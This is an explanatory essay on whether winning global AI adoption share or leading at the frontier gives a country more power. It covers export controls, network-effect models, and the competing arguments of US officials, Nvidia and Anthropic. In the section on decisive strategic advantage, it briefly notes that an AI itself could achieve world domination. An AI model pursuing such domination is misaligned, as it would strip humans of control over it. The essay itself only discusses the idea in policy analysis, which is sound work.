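# Whether Global AI Adoption Share Matters More Than Frontier Capability Leadership

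## What adoption share and frontier leadership mean

Adoption share and frontier leadership are two measures of a country's standing in artificial intelligence (AI). A country's adoption share is the part of the world's AI use that runs on its chips, clouds or models. Frontier leadership means having the most capable AI systems, released or unreleased. Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about which makes a country more powerful.

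The adoption-first view is that the largest share of global use gives more lasting power than frontier leadership. The frontier-first view is that capability decides the outcome, and market share either follows from it or stops mattering. A third view puts more weight on domestic diffusion, the spread of AI through a country's own firms, government and armed forces, than on either. The disagreement matters in practice, especially for export controls, the government rules that ban selling or giving access to a technology abroad or require a licence for it. People who care most about adoption share usually want to sell advanced chips widely, while those who care most about the frontier often want to restrict sales.

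### The layers of the AI stack

The AI stack is the set of layers that together deliver AI to a user, though people divide it in different ways. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, counts five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. President Trump's executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) also has five, but it combines chips with cloud services, leaves out energy, and lists data pipelines and security as separate entries. Four layers are enough for most of the argument.

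Chips are the bottom layer of the AI stack. AI work needs processors that do many calculations in parallel, such as Nvidia's H200 and the Ascend line from China's Huawei. Most of these processors are graphics processing units (GPUs). The company that designs a chip often pays a factory in another country to make it, so an "American chip" may be designed in the United States but made elsewhere.

Data centres house those chips by the thousand, and cloud companies rent out time on them over the internet, so a customer can use a chip in another country without importing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule on this remote access in November 2026. The announcement (BIS, 2026) refers to "super intelligence" chips, which is the Trump administration's current term for AI chips in general and does not mean machines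 smarter than people.

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. "Frontier" usually refers to the model layer. Applications are the products that companies build on models, such as coding assistants, tutoring software and drug-discovery platforms. Huang says economic value is created in the application layer and that every application draws on all the layers below. This account is true but limited, and it suits the commercial interests of his company, which sells chips for everybody's data centres.

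A country can lead at one layer and trail at the next. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have plenty of the capital and energy that American companies badly want for data centres, but they depend on American chips. In a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Sam Winter-Levy described Microsoft's dismay at how long it waited for licences to ship components for its partnership with the Emirati company G42. The wait continued even after G42 had reportedly sold its Chinese investments and removed its Huawei equipment.

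Different countries can also supply different layers of a single product. When a Chinese model runs on Nvidia chips, each answer adds to China's share at the model layer and to America's at the chip layer. American officials have worried about this case. Alongside its *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS issued guidance on the possible consequences of letting American chips train and run Chinese models. A figure for "America's share of AI" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the layer.

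### Training and inference

Training is the computation that produces a model. The developer runs enormous amounts of text, code and other material through the model and gradually adjusts its weights to improve the outputs. Training a frontier model takes thousands of the best chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model, with its weights fixed, to answer users' queries. A developer pays most of the cost of training before the model has any customers, while inference costs grow with the number of customers.

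Roughly, frontier leadership depends on chips for training, and adoption share depends on chips for inference. Winter-Levy argued that because inference may in some cases need fewer cutting-edge GPUs, China could soon offer foreign governments local data centres that compete with remote American clouds, even while it lagged in the best chips. This division has blurred since 2024. Models that reason at length or work for hours as agents use a lot of inference on a single task, and developers now run models in bulk as part of training them. A shortage of good chips therefore hurts both frontier leadership and adoption.

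### Open and closed models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers send in queries and receive answers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, subject to its licence. ("Open source" strictly requires more, such as the training code, but people use the terms loosely.) The White House described the advantages of open models in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Startups can build on an open model without depending on one supplier. Businesses and governments can use it on sensitive data that they could not send to an outside company. Academics can run experiments that require the weights.

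A company can meter a closed model, charge for it and switch it off. Anthropic switched off two models on the day it received a government order, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A developer that releases a model's weights gives up this control. Nobody can recall the model after people have copied it, and the developer may not earn anything from them or even know who they are. When American regulators first placed an export control on model weights, in January 2025, they applied it only to certain advanced closed models, according to the Federal Register summary of the rule.

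Adoption share won with open weights brings less direct revenue than share won with a closed service, and almost no ability to cut off anyone's access. It might still bring influence. The Action Plan says open models have geostrategic value because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research.

### The best model, the most use at home, the most use abroad

People who say a country is "winning" at AI often conflate having the best model, using AI the most and supplying the most AI to other countries. A country can easily lead in one of these without leading in the others. If a laboratory reserves the world's best system for its own staff, its country leads in frontier capability but gains no adoption share from that system. A country that builds no models can put foreign ones into every hospital and ministry, achieving wide domestic diffusion with nothing to export.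 A company with a second-rate model may gain customers on several continents because the model is cheap or runs on hardware they already own.

"Most use" could mean the most users, queries, revenue or installed chips. A country that gives a model away free will look much stronger by users and queries than by revenue.

In July 2025 the White House's Action Plan called for America to have the most powerful AI systems in the world and to lead in applying them. It identified the bottleneck at home as "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large, established organisations, with health care among the slowest sectors. The executive order on exports, signed the same day, added worldwide adoption of American technology as an aim alongside frontier leadership.

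These aims compete when chips are scarce, because American laboratories cannot train on chips that go to foreign data centres. The rule that made H200 sales to China possible (Federal Register, 2026) addressed this by requiring exporters to certify that the sales would not delay any American customer's order.

Which aim deserves priority may depend on how fast rivals can copy. Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* contrasts two scenarios, and having the best model is not enough in either. If copying is fast, the advantage goes to whoever integrates AI best into companies, defence and public administration, which is an argument for domestic diffusion. If infrastructure is the bottleneck, the advantage goes to whoever controls the channels through which others access AI.

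### What "power" could mean

People in this dispute use "power" for at least four things, and evidence about one of them often says little about the rest.

Income is the most obvious benefit, and it has two sources that are easily confused. A country can earn revenue by selling AI abroad, or it can raise productivity at home, even with AI it bought from someone else.

The US government officially justified its first big chip controls on military grounds. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) cited China's use of advanced computing to develop weapons, make faster and more accurate military decisions, and run autonomous military systems. Frontier capability contributes directly to military power if the armed forces use it, while foreign market share contributes only indirectly, perhaps by funding research.

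The ability to coerce requires a chokepoint, a position in a network from which its holder can cut others off. Having many foreign customers creates one only if those customers would find it hard to go elsewhere.

Influence over rules covers technical standards and, more loosely, the values embedded in a system. The analyst Dean Ball, whom Winter-Levy quotes, holds that information technologies carry cultural and political values, so successful exporters spread their values too. On its website for the *AI Action Plan*, the White House goes further and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards" and gain economic and security benefits. This prediction combines several causal claims, and some could be true while others are false.

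*AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) divides the power that governments and companies gain from AI into instrumental, structural and discursive forms, across the domains of violence, markets and rights. Academics generally use "instrumental power" to mean the ability to make a particular party do something, "structural power" to mean control over the conditions in which others choose, and "discursive power" to mean influence over what others regard as normal or legitimate. A country gains instrumental power from a better-armed military, and it has structural power if other countries' ministries run on its cloud services, even when it threatens nobody.

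### Winter-Levy's map: control, diffusion and leverage

Winter-Levy gave an early account of the American side of the dispute in an essay in December 2024, shortly before Trump returned to office. The essay draws on dozens of interviews with companies, academics and officials, some of them in Abu Dhabi, Bangalore and Riyadh. Winter-Levy sorts opinion on AI exports into three strategies, but warns that the groupings are crude and that one person may favour controls on chips and oppose them on software.

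A strategy of control would limit the most advanced AI to a small group of countries, including America's Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) and probably Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates would be excluded. Much of the reasoning comes from a June 2024 memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought that breakthroughs big enough to change the balance of power could come within a few years. If he is right, a data centre in the Gulf is a strategic asset on foreign soil. The host could steal the model weights or seize the building, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Some supporters also argue that as more countries reach the frontier, it becomes harder for any of them to slow down and test for safety. The strategy assumes that excluded countries cannot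 get comparable chips from China, and Winter-Levy doubted that this would always be true.

Under a diffusion strategy, the United States would spread its AI abroad as fast as possible. Support came mainly from American business and from analysts who expected slower progress. The commercial argument is that once an organisation has built its software on one company's cloud, switching is expensive, so the first seller tends to keep the customer. Supporters also argued that if the United States refused to sell, China would. Saudi Arabia, which faced limits on buying American chips, was already investing in the Chinese model developer Zhipu AI.

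Winter-Levy puts a different argument under the same heading. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, shift the balance of power slowly, by raising productivity across a whole economy. This is a good reason to doubt that a brief lead in invention decides much, but a weaker reason to chase foreign customers, because the gains go to the country that uses the technology.

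A strategy of leverage would sell AI technology in exchange for political concessions. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI wanted buyers to accept security conditions, such as protecting model weights from theft. Others would ask for concessions unrelated to AI, including military basing rights or votes at the United Nations. It is hard to judge what the technology is worth, and American negotiators could give it away for minor favours or ask for so much that the buyer turns to China. Bargaining also takes time. Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that Beijing was citing the G42 delays as proof of American arrogance and unreliability.

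Control is close to the frontier-first view and diffusion to the adoption-first view. According to Winter-Levy, the disagreement between their supporters often stems from different expectations about when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the economy or the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. If it is a few years away, even a short lead is worth a lot of lost sales, but if AI will take decades to spread through economies and armies, losing those sales looks like the bigger mistake. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* takes a mixed position, treating America's frontier lead as a narrow and probably shrinking window in which to shape how AI spreads.

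American policy since then has not settled on one strategy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) described a shift from Biden's reliance on chip controls to Trump's promotion of the full AI stack overseas. Yet the remote-access rule of November 2026 also imposed new licence requirements on chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt, so the rule may favour American cloud providers in those countries over local companies that want to buy American chips.

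### Chronology

- **7 October 2022:** BIS restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them.
- **15 January 2025:** The Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes as a framework for controlling AI's global spread.
- **13 May 2025:** BIS announced the rule's repeal and stopped enforcing it, though the formal repeal came later.
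- **23 July 2025:** The White House published the AI Action Plan, and Trump signed the order on exporting the American stack.
- **8 December 2025:** Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to "approved customers" in China, Fortune (2025) reported.
- **12 June 2026:** The US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an order it lifted on 30 June, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.
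- **19 November 2026:** The rule on remote access to chips took effect and formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster noted.

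## The case for winning the largest share of global AI use

The adoption-first view was close to official American policy in 2025, when two former technology investors, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, advised the White House on AI. Nvidia's Jensen Huang made a similar argument. All three wanted the world to run on American technology, but they gave different reasons and measured success differently.

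Sacks set the best-known target in June 2025, when he was Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He told an Amazon cloud conference that if American technology made up about 80 percent of global computing power in five years, "that's winning in my view", MeriTalk reported. He thought the race had three parts: out-innovating China, building more infrastructure, and having the largest ecosystem, meaning the partners, developers and customers around a technology. He thought Washington was bad at ecosystems because regulators want to restrict technology, while Silicon Valley wants people to adopt it. A month later, he said an 80 percent share for Huawei would mean America had done something very wrong, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* (2025).

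Krishnan, then the senior policy adviser for AI, said "the metric is market share", and in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* he applies this to chips, models and applications together. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) reports that he told another audience the world should use American chips and models, "Not Chinese models or Chinese chips". His example was an agreement under which partners in the United Arab Emirates would build US-aligned data centres and buy American chips.

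Huang's argument is mostly about developers. In remarks to CNBC that the newsletter Sinocism reproduced, he said that the platform with the most developers wins, as the iPhone and Windows did. He says that half the world's AI researchers are in China, so he wants them to build on American technology. He has also said that the American stack should be the global standard and compared it to the dollar, according to Wccftech. In October 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero, Fortune (2025) reported.

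Neither official still holds the same post. Sacks stepped down in March 2026 to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (Reuters). His co-chair is Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, and Huang is a member (The Daily Signal). A September 2026 CBS News headline, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, still described Sacks as a top Trump adviser on AI. Krishnan left in June 2026, planning to start an outside institution on AI policy (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). He is now raising a venture fund of about $500 million (The Information, *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the title of AI czar in October (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton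 as new AI czar*).

### The reasoning behind the policy

The White House's Action Plan, in which Krishnan had a central role, links having the largest AI ecosystem to controlling global standards. It argues that the United States should export AI while it leads in chips, models and data centres, because that lead may not last. The aim is to build an enduring alliance of countries that run on American AI before rivals supply them. This version of the adoption-first view needs frontier capability, because better products are easier to sell.

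American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* argues that America should win on quantity and price as well as performance, since Chinese developers are giving capable models away. It also argues that export controls hurt America more, and China less, as China develops substitutes, and that controls on general-purpose AI may already have stopped being useful. The essay doesn't estimate how much influence a given share would bring, or how quickly Chinese substitutes would improve without controls.

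Muhaj and Kennedy (2026) make a more careful case in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*. They accept that America needs to lead in performance, but they describe the frontier as a premium, low-volume part of the export market. Most customers want something affordable that works in their language and on modest infrastructure. A competitor can watch what frontier systems do, copy enough of it and sell the result cheaply, which could leave America with only the expensive end of the market.

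A supplier can lose customers it is allowed to sell to. Governments in poorer countries plan digital infrastructure over several years, and many are short of capital. They will hesitate to rely on a supplier whose access rules change every few months, and may prefer a rival that offers a loan and engineers along with the technology, even if the rival's model is no better.

But "low-volume" doesn't describe consumer chatbots well. Hundreds of millions of people use frontier companies' products, though the free versions often run on smaller models. A company can sell a premium model to a few customers and a cheaper version to everyone else.

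### Beijing's version

China's government made foreign adoption of Chinese AI a goal well before Sacks set his target. Its 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan aimed to make China the world leader in AI by 2030, according to a commentary from King's College London. The plan encouraged Chinese AI companies to expand abroad and called for faster use of AI in the countries of the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. It also urged companies to help write or lead international standards, so that the standards would bring Chinese products into foreign markets. The White House instead expects widespread use to come first and control of standards to follow.

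More recent Chinese documents make the case in terms of development. In its August 2025 guidelines on "AI Plus", a programme for using AI across the economy, the State Council described AI as an international public good. It promised to make open-source technology accessible and to help Global South countries build their own AI capacity. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published three days after the American plan, similarly offered shared infrastructure and open-source cooperation. Neither document includes a figure comparable to Sacks's 80 percent.

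The generous language is compatible with self-interest. A country that trails at the frontier and has fewer good chips can compete more easily on price and openness than on performance. American Global Strategies expects Beijing to use exports to tie developing countries to Chinese technical standards and forms of governance, and Huang expects an "AI Belt and Road". In CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), the transcript of an event at the Washington think tank, the host, John Hamre, recalled that Premier Li Qiang had invited other countries to work with China on AI at a G20 summit to which the United States had not sent a delegation.

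### Four claims that can come apart

Supporters of the adoption-first view argue, among other things, that use attracts developers, whose work attracts more use. Huang explains Nvidia's position this way. He says the company had about 25 years to build tools, applications and relationships around CUDA, the software that lets programmers use Nvidia's chips for general computing, and that nobody paid attention for much of that time.

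Another claim is that the most widely used product becomes the standard. Sacks said market share was a way to measure whether American technology had become the standard. The claim is plausible if "standard" means the default choice, but a product's popularity does not automatically give its home government control over technical rules.

Sales may also deny a rival the scale it needs. Krishnan defended limited chip exports to China, arguing that they take revenue from Huawei and slow its progress. Huang cites 5G mobile networks as an example. Huawei grew large by serving about a billion phone users at home, with little foreign competition, and then exported. He expects Chinese engineers without access to Nvidia to build a complete AI stack and export that too. He told CSIS that China's chip industry was doubling every year while the industry elsewhere grew by 20 to 30 percent. At those rates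 China would close a tenfold gap in about five years, although doubling gets harder as an industry grows.

The remaining claim is that dependence gives the supplier influence. American Global Strategies warns that countries which fall behind will be vulnerable to coercion by those that supply their technology. But Kratsios, an American official, promised foreign governments at a summit in India that American companies would build infrastructure the buyer would own, as Muhaj and Kennedy report. Sellers will have less leverage the more fully they keep that promise.

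Someone could accept that developers cluster around popular platforms but doubt that this lets a government coerce anyone. The denial argument could be right even if no customer is locked in, because Huawei loses revenue whenever a customer buys elsewhere.

### Increasing returns

The developer argument rests on an economic theory that W. Brian Arthur set out in a 1989 article on competing technologies. He modelled adopters with different tastes who arrive in random order and who each get more from a technology the more people have already adopted it. A run of early adopters who happen to favour one technology can put it so far ahead that even people who would otherwise have preferred the alternative choose it. The market then locks into that technology, which may be the worse one.

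In a 1985 article on network externalities, Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro emphasized that buyers care how large a network will become, so a product can win partly because people expect it to win. They also found that firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility with rivals, while firms with small networks tend to want it, because compatibility lets the smaller firm's customers benefit from the larger network too.

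A small example shows when a lead in share is worth something. Suppose a new user values a stack at its quality plus *n* times its market share, where *n* measures how much the user gains from other people's use. Stack A has quality 10 and stack B has quality 8, and they divide the market between them. The user chooses B if

8 + *n* × (B's share) > 10 + *n* × (A's share),

which means that B's lead in share has to be greater than 2/*n*.

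With *n* = 5, the next user picks B only if B's lead is more than 40 percentage points. At 70 to 30, both stacks are worth 11.5 and the user is indifferent. At 80 to 20, B is worth 12 and A 11, so the next user picks B, the worse technology, and its lead grows. At 60 to 40, A is worth 12 and B 11, so B starts losing ground. With *n* = 1, B would need an impossible lead of 200 points, so every new user picks A, even if everyone before them picked B.

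| Weight on share (*n*) | Lead at which B draws level | Market split at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 points | Impossible |
| 2 | 100 points | B has 100%, A has 0% |
| 4 | 50 points | 75 to 25 |
| 5 | 40 points | 70 to 30 |
| 10 | 20 points | 60 to 40 |

The quality gap matters as much as *n* does. If A improves from 10 to 14 while *n* stays at 5, the gap is 6, and no lead in share can make up for B's lower quality. In AI, this gap corresponds to the frontier premium, the advantage of the best systems over cheap alternatives. So the adoption-first view is strongest when *n* is large and the premium is small. A sudden jump in capability could undo a market position that took decades to build.

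The example leaves out price and assumes all users want the same thing. If some strongly prefer a stack for its price, language or politics, both stacks can survive. The example also assumes users benefit equally from adoption anywhere. A Chinese programmer may care far more about the tools other Chinese programmers use than about Nvidia's share in Brazil, in which case the world could settle into two separate networks. Huang fears a version of this split in which open models run only on foreign technology and the American stack serves a closed ecosystem.

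### Where other people's use matters most

Huang's case is strongest for chip software. Programs written for CUDA do not run unchanged on Huawei's or Google's chips, and every library or bug fix that one Nvidia user publishes can help the others. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang said computing is unlike the car market, where buyers can easily change brands. He pointed instead to x86 and Arm, the processor designs that dominate personal computers and phones. Moving software off them is so expensive that most people do not try.

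Patel replied that Anthropic already runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Huang answered that this takes a lot of work, and that customers in the Middle East or the Global South will want models that run well out of the box. Both could be right, because a company that spends billions on chips can pay engineers to rewrite its software, while a ministry or a startup often cannot. If so, *n* is small for the largest buyers and large for everyone else. The largest buyers also account for much of the world's AI computing power, so Sacks's 80 percent target depends heavily on the customers who can most easily switch.

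Patel also objected that Chinese competitors flourished even though Tesla sold excellent electric cars in China and Apple sold excellent phones there. Huang replied that neither company had a developer ecosystem like Nvidia's. This reply works for Tesla but is harder to accept for Apple, since Huang himself cites the iPhone as a platform that won through its developers.

The commercial case for diffusion relies on switching costs, which make it hard for cloud customers to leave. These costs do not depend on a provider's share of the world market, and they help it keep existing customers but not attract new ones. In the example, if *n* is zero and leaving B costs 3, B's existing customers stay because moving to A would leave them with 7 instead of 8, but every new customer still picks A. Cloud services also have some network effect, since a popular cloud has more trained engineers and more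 compatible software. Switching costs are a good reason to reach a country before it has chosen a provider, but they give a supplier little help in the next country.

*n* can be close to zero at the model layer. Many suppliers accept requests in the same format, so a developer whose program reaches several models through one service can often switch between them by changing a single line of code. Most users gain little from knowing that a model is popular elsewhere. Some customers build tests and instructions around a particular model, or connect it to so many internal tools that replacing it takes weeks. But a supplier whose customers have not done this can lose its share as fast as it won it.

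Open-weight models may have a larger network effect, because developers publish adapted versions and tools for the popular ones. Huang told CSIS that America was about six months ahead at the frontier and that China was far ahead in open source. He worries that the popularity of open models will affect which chips people buy. If the most popular ones ran best on Huawei hardware, people who wanted to use them would have a reason to buy Huawei's chips. He told Patel that it would be a "horrible outcome" for America if DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, released a model on Huawei first. Patel pointed out that an open model can run on any company's chips. That is true in principle, but adapting a model to a chip takes engineering, and Huawei would have less of it to do if the developer had designed the model for Huawei's hardware.

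### Is market share a seller's measure?

Huang runs a company, and companies measure success by market share. Sacks and Krishnan came from technology investing. Their backgrounds may explain why they tend to count a sale as a gain without asking what the buyer will do with the product, although this does not make them wrong.

Sacks's own criteria conflict when chips are scarce. In the speech in which he set the 80 percent target, he also said that America should have the most computing power and, ideally, a large advantage over China. During a shortage, sending a chip to Riyadh instead of Texas reduces that advantage without adding to Nvidia's total sales. American companies' share of the world's chips barely changes unless the sale takes a customer from Huawei. When chips are plentiful, this conflict mostly disappears, and a foreign sale can add to total American chip sales.

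Supporters disagree on what to count. Sacks spoke of global computing power in June 2025 and of American companies' market share in July. Krishnan suggested counting the tokens, or pieces of text, that models process, but Axios noted that this would be hard to do for Chinese systems. If everyone used Chinese models on Nvidia chips, America's share would be 100% by Sacks's June measure but zero if measured by the tokens that American models process.

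Government policy has not consistently followed the measure. Axios pointed out that the administration wanted a cut of Nvidia's revenue from China, which would take money from a company it says it wants to grow.

### A Chinese model on an American chip

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objects that selling chips to China defeats the purpose of winning share for the whole stack, because even older American chips help Chinese companies improve their models, which then compete with American ones. Patel asked Huang what America would gain if a Chinese company used Nvidia hardware to train a model that can find flaws in American software, then exported that model. Huang agreed that this would not be good. He said that America should stay ahead and talk to China about what not to use AI for, but America could do both regardless of who sold the chips.

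Huang's better argument is that China already has enough chips. Patel cited estimates that China could produce only about a tenth as much computing power as the United States, and said that Huawei's 910C had a third to half the performance of Nvidia's H200. Huang replied that Chinese companies could compensate by using more chips, since they have abundant energy, and that Huawei had shipped "millions".

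The effect of selling H200s to China depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or chips. Suppose one H200 does the work of two Huawei 910Cs. If a Chinese company buys the H200 and two 910Cs go unsold as a result, China's computing power stays the same and Huawei loses revenue, as Krishnan intended. But if Huawei can sell everything it makes, someone else buys those two chips, so Huawei loses nothing and China has the H200 as well. Patel's production estimates point towards a shortage of chips, in which case the sales would help Chinese AI developers more than they would hurt Huawei. Huang's account of plentiful Chinese supply fits Krishnan's argument better, but it also makes it less obvious why Chinese companies would need Nvidia.

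By September 2025, Beijing had told China's large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. Axios read this as a possible sign that Beijing accepted Krishnan's reasoning and wanted to protect Huawei. Washington can permit sales to China, but it cannot make Chinese companies buy, and if they don't, Huawei loses no revenue to Nvidia.

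## The case that the most capable AI decides the outcome

The case for winning market share is strongest when rival products are close in quality. The frontier-first view predicts that the best AI will not stay close to the rest. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. AI systems come to do most of the work of AI research.
2. The country with the best systems then improves them faster than its rivals can, so its advantage grows.
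3. That country can turn the advantage into military, cyber and economic superiority before anyone catches up.
4. Once it has that superiority, it no longer matters who had the most customers beforehand.

A critic has to break only one of these, and most critics go for the third.

### From Bostrom to Amodei

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the central term, "decisive strategic advantage", in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism website EA Forum, describes it as a superiority great enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". That may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction. The holder could be a state, a company or the AI itself.

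Bostrom thought much depended on takeoff speed, how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. If the change takes days or weeks, one project will probably finish before the next one starts. If it takes decades, several will advance together. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued in 2019 that even a slower takeoff could let one project dominate, because the leader can hoard its innovations and lengthen its lead.

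Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 memo, *Situational Awareness*, added dates and named China as the rival. It extrapolated the growth of computing power to forecast AI that could do any remote job by about 2027, and vastly superhuman AI about a year later, once AI was speeding up AI research. The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* describes superintelligence as a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Aschenbrenner also compared it to the advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of a few decades destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost few soldiers. If AI compresses decades of research into a year or two, a lead of a year or two could have the same effect.

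These ideas have had supporters in Washington under both Biden and Trump. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that, after the release of ChatGPT, a belief spread through policy circles that human-level AI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever got it first. The article says this belief shaped the Biden administration's attempt to slow China down. Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in June 2026 that China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026).

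Dario Amodei has probably done the most to keep this argument in public view. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025), he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote that AI would probably become the most powerful and strategic technology in history. They expected systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners by 2027.

Amodei's later essays put more weight on the first premise. According to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI was writing most of the code at the big AI companies by 2026, though four years earlier it could hardly program. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that progress had sped up drastically since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The same essay supports the third premise by arguing that a Chinese lead would put projects tied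 to the Communist Party in a position to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises this passage.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

The most detailed recent version of this argument is *2028*, a policy paper that Anthropic, Amodei's company, published in May 2026. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and describes two worlds that could result, depending on what American policymakers do now.

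The paper divides the contest into four fronts: intelligence (who develops the most capable models), domestic adoption (who integrates AI best into business and government), global distribution (whose AI stack the world economy runs on), and resilience (a country's ability to stay politically stable through the economic upheaval). Anthropic ranks intelligence first because it expects model capabilities to have the largest geopolitical consequences and to drive adoption and distribution.

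In May, Anthropic estimated that American models led Chinese ones in intelligence by at least several months. It thought the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from distilling American models (training weaker models on the outputs of stronger ones). In the first scenario, they do both. An American laboratory releases a much more capable model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, and Chinese companies win few customers outside a small group of autocracies.

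The paper also concedes that China's gains could outweigh the disadvantage of having less intelligent models if it puts near-frontier systems to work faster and more effectively at home and wins foreign customers with cheap, subsidised AI. In Anthropic's second scenario, for example, Chinese models are still a few months behind, but China uses them better in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba data centres full of older chips also spread through poorer countries and give Beijing influence there.

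Capability matters more than adoption only if the lead is large enough. In Anthropic's own scenarios, a lead of one to two years outweighs a rival's better adoption, but a lead of a few months doesn't. Anthropic doesn't estimate how long the lead must be, although the dispute between the frontier-first and adoption-first views largely depends on it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the frontier-first view, as Nvidia does in the adoption-first view. It sells access to frontier models, and limits on Chinese laboratories restrict its competitors.

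### Share becomes irrelevant, or share follows capability

People who put frontier capability first make a strong claim and a weak one, often in the same document. The strong claim, which needs all four premises, is that share becomes irrelevant because a country with overwhelming technological superiority does not need foreign customers. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, rejects this claim. In the Council's interview *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, he describes the belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, will have a model so powerful that "nobody will ever catch you up".

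The weak claim is that capability drives share, because customers want the best product. It does not depend on any of the four. Someone could hold it while expecting AI to improve as gradually as cars do, and much of it is compatible with the adoption-first view.

An unreleased model can still do research and look for flaws in a rival's software, so it matters to the strong claim but not to the weak one. If cheap Chinese models take customers from better American ones, that is evidence against the weak claim but hardly any against the strong one, whose supporters think those customers won't matter in the end.

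### How a constant lag becomes a widening gap

People usually measure a lead at the frontier in months, but the size of the resulting capability gap depends on the speed of progress. If capability doubles every *D* months and a follower is *L* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*). A six-month lead is therefore a factor of about 1.4 if capability doubles every year and 64 if it doubles every month, even though the follower reaches each milestone six months after the leader in both cases.

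| Time for capability to double | 6 months behind | 12 months behind | 24 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 months | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 1 month | 64 | 4,096 | about 17 million |

These factors are hard to interpret because capability has no natural unit. If effective computing power is what doubles, a model with 64 times as much might make only somewhat fewer mistakes. The gap also closes if progress stops, since a follower six months behind a leader that has hit a ceiling catches up completely in six months. Fast progress therefore gives the leader a temporary advantage, and how much that matters depends on what a country can do in that time.

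The lag may grow. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart. At equal capability, this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast. The advantage in speed is smaller than the advantage in computing power because research does not divide neatly among more workers and experiments. If two laboratories started level at those speeds, the slower one would be about 5.7 months behind after a year, and the gap would keep growing. This assumes that the slower laboratory cannot copy the faster one, and Parrack warns that the American lead is illusory if China can steal or distil American models.

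### Does self-improvement compound?

The second premise requires each improvement from AI-assisted research to make the next one easier, or at least not much harder. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, doubt this. Diminishing returns are normal in technology, and each further step in the performance of existing AI models requires multiplying the computing used. They expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to be the ultimate limits, and China is adding electricity generation very quickly. Unless self-improvement has exponential returns, they argue, competitors will catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves.

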